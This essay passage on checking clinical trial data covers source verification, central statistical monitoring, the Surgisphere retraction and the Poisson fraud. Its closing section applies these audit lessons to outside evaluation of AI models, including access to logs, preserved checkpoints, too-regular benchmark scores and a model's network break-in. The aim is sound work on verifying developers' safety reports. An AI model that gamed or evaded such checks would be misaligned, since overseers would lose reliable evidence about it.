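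Checking trial data against hospital records may find little to correct, as I-SPY COVID, a recent trial of COVID-19 drugs, shows. The organisers had hospitals fill in a short checklist for each patient every day, and some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically. Nobody compared the data with hospital records while the trial was enrolling patients. After the organisers had closed every part of the trial, one of the funders insisted on a check, which covered 333 of the 1,111 patients. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the check changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. It corrected the day of recovery in nine cases and added two adverse events, but changed no conclusion. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 49 hours and $4,900 for each changed field.

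Abbasi and colleagues conclude that careful data collection could make manual checks of this kind unnecessary. But they were assessing a system that the trial's own organisers had designed, and they had no known fraud to look for. Their conclusion is still plausible for ordinary mistakes. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* points out that random errors hardly bias a sufficiently large randomised trial, because they are about as common on one treatment as on the other.

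Partial checking can reduce monitoring costs. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* describes a trial in which monitors spent 12.0 hours per patient at hospitals where they verified everything and 9.7 hours at hospitals where they switched to partial checks. Corrections per patient were similar, at 24.3 and 21.8 respectively.

Source-data verification checks trial forms against patients' charts, but nobody knows how many errors it misses. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. The studies had compared one way of checking with another, without an independent record of the truth. Because the method tests only whether the form and chart agree, a hospital that invents a patient and writes a matching chart will pass.

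### Looking for the hospital that differs

Central statistical monitoring can sometimes expose invented charts. The coordinating centre compares data from all the hospitals and looks for any hospital whose figures differ from the rest or are improbably regular. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs that look for values too close to the average, too many numbers with the same last digit, odd correlations, and clinic visits on weekends or holidays. They describe this as much cheaper than visiting every hospital.

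Unusually clean data can also be a sign of fabrication. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* looked for centres with few missing values, few adverse events or several patients with the same pattern of visits. Real patients miss appointments and have unrelated illnesses, which a person inventing data may forget to include.

The two kinds of check have different weaknesses.

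| Problem | Comparing forms with charts | Comparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A few altered dates, with the originals still in the charts | Finds them if the auditor picks those charts | Usually misses them |
| Invented patients with matching charts | Usually misses them | May find them if the figures are too regular |
| Scattered typing errors | Finds many of them | Finds mainly extreme or impossible values |
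| All hospitals misread the same instruction | May find the mistake | Misses it, because no hospital stands out |

Central monitoring might have exposed Poisson if he had left a pattern. If many of his patients had entered a trial just before the deadline, while patients at other hospitals were spread more evenly, a simple chart of the delays before entry would have shown it. But a handful of changed dates in the early years would probably have gone unnoticed.

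The statistician should not know in advance which hospital is under suspicion, as in a blind analysis in physics. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) took this precaution when they reanalysed a trial with known fraud. But some honest hospitals will look suspicious by chance. If 100 honest hospitals each undergo 20 checks with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 20 of the 2,000 checks will raise false alarms.

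### Blood pressures that hardly vary

Suppose that blood pressure in a trial has a standard deviation of 15 points at most hospitals, but only 5 points among the 20 patients at one of them. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 25 at that hospital and 225 elsewhere. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician calculates

(n − 1) × (hospital's variance ÷ usual variance) = 19 × (25 ÷ 225) ≈ 2.1

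If the readings follow a normal distribution and the hospital's patients vary as much as everyone else's, this number should average about 19. A value of 2.1 or less would occur about six times in ten million. Even if the centre had run 1,000 such checks, chance would be a very poor explanation.

There are other innocent explanations. The hospital may have enrolled only people with pressures between 130 and 147, because a doctor misunderstood the eligibility rules or the clinic treats a narrow group of patients. That alone would give a standard deviation of about 5, even if every reading were genuine. A faulty monitor could also show nearly the same pressure for everyone, making the readings wrong without anyone having lied.

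The probability of fraud depends on how common these explanations are. Imagine that ten of 1,000 hospitals invent data and that five of those report pressures that vary this little. If 15 honest hospitals do so as well, because of their patients or their equipment, only five of the 20 suspicious hospitals are fraudulent. The centre can then look for a second sign. If three of the five fraudulent hospitals and one of the 15 honest ones also report routine visits on public holidays, three of the four hospitals with both signs are fraudulent. (All these figures are invented.)

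Unusually low variance in a hospital's data would justify a visit but not an accusation. An auditor at the hospital can inspect the monitor and the charts, and perhaps phone some of the patients. Ordinary variance doesn't prove the data are honest either, because a forger who knows about the test can pass it by adding more variation.

### Surgisphere's 671 hospitals

On 22 May 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19. The study used a database from the American company Surgisphere. According to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*, the study purportedly covered 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals, and it linked the drug to lower survival. France's drug regulator stopped new patients from joining trials of hydroxychloroquine.

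Other researchers soon questioned the data, and *The Lancet* issued a warning on 2 June. Outside auditors then tried to check the study, but Surgisphere did not let them inspect the full database. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that three of the four authors retracted the paper on 5 June because they could not complete an independent audit. Another study based on Surgisphere's data, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was also retracted.

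Surgisphere had already influenced the debate about another drug. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes an April 2020 preprint co-written by the company's owner, Sapan Desai. The preprint reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who received ivermectin had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not. A second version, which compared similar patients, put the death rate with ivermectin at 1.4%. Readers could see that the figure had doubled, but they could not check the patients' records to find out which version was better.

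The study in *The Lancet* reported data from 671 hospitals, but all of it came through one company, Surgisphere, which said it had collected the hospitals' records. A false report from Surgisphere could therefore affect every number in the paper, whereas one from a single hospital would hardly have mattered. Statistical comparisons between the hospitals would also have been weak evidence that the data were accurate, because Surgisphere supplied all the figures.

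The failed audit left readers with no good reason to rely on the study, although it did not prove that the data were false. On the day of the retraction, investigators running RECOVERY, a large randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among patients in hospital. Doctors therefore had evidence independent of Surgisphere that the drug did not help.

The retraction took 14 days, while NSABP's corrected paper took more than five years. The *Lancet* study was about a drug that governments were arguing over, so many experts examined it immediately. B-06 had changed breast cancer treatment, but its readers had no reason to suspect one hospital, and the people who knew about the fraud did not publicise it.

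### What AI evaluators can copy

NSABP's auditors discovered the "vrai" and "faux" labels because they had the right to visit St. Luc and inspect its files. Surgisphere's auditors had no such right, and the authors who used its data asked for an inspection only after publishing. AI evaluators are often in a position closer to that of Surgisphere's auditors. For example, the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not search OpenAI's records. After the Poisson affair, NCI proposed a right of immediate access to trial data in a usable format. An AI evaluator could ask for a similar right to logs and test results before starting work, while it could still change its plans or withdraw if refused.

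St. Luc had also kept its charts, so investigators could recheck cases from 13 years earlier. An AI developer's logs might expire long before that. At a meeting about NCI's proposals, Charles Coltman, who chaired another group of cancer researchers, suggested keeping a fixed copy of the data behind each publication, because trial databases change constantly. AI developers and evaluators could do the same with the checkpoint, transcripts and scoring code behind each safety report. The checkpoint is the hardest of these to share, but the developer can store it and publish its digest.

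The comparison between hospitals would be harder to copy in AI evaluation, because dozens of hospitals measure the same things in the same way, whereas an AI model may have three outside evaluators who all run different tests. Evaluators can instead compare repeated runs of one test, but suspiciously similar totals can have an honest explanation. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 31, 31, 30, 31 and 32 of the same 100 tasks in five runs. If the model had a 31% chance of solving each task, the totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and these would look too regular. But if it always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves 68 and sometimes solves the other two, an honest tester would get totals like these. Evaluators could check the transcripts to see which explanation is right.

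The penalties in the Poisson case were severe but uneven. Poisson could not receive US government research money for eight years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies* reports that his hospital forced him to retire. According to The Cancer Letter's *US Sues St. Luc Hospital For Grant Funds*, the US government sued the hospital for $518,000. Investigators did not hold the data managers responsible, but the managers lost their jobs when the hospital's funding ended. Fisher, who had reported the fraud, lost the chairmanship of NSABP, although the Office of Research Integrity made no finding of misconduct against him.

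NCI had reasons to remove Fisher, including the delay in publishing corrections. But an organisation that sees the person who reported a fraud lose his post may conclude that it is safer not to look for fraud. NCI's proposed rules were a better response. They would require research groups to report suspected fraud at once and publish a reanalysis by a deadline, and would let NCI do the reanalysis itself if a group failed to. An agreement between an AI developer and an evaluator could contain the same terms, with a penalty for missing the deadline and none for reporting the error. To meet the earlier condition for honest reporting, the agreement would also need checks that are likely enough to catch a lie.

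Evaluators can also test whether a conclusion holds without one contributor's data, as Fisher and colleagues did with St. Luc. They should treat favourable and unfavourable findings differently. If only one evaluator got the model to break into a network, removing that result would leave a reassuring conclusion even if the break-in was genuine, so the others should try to replay the attack first.

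The developer is the hardest contributor to leave out. Evaluators can ignore its test results and check whether their own tests support the same conclusion. But if they cannot confirm that they tested the checkpoint customers will use, they have to rely on the developer's statement that they did, because all their conclusions about the product depend on it. Ten evaluators who test one developer's model can then resemble the 671 hospitals in Surgisphere's database, whose data all came through one company.
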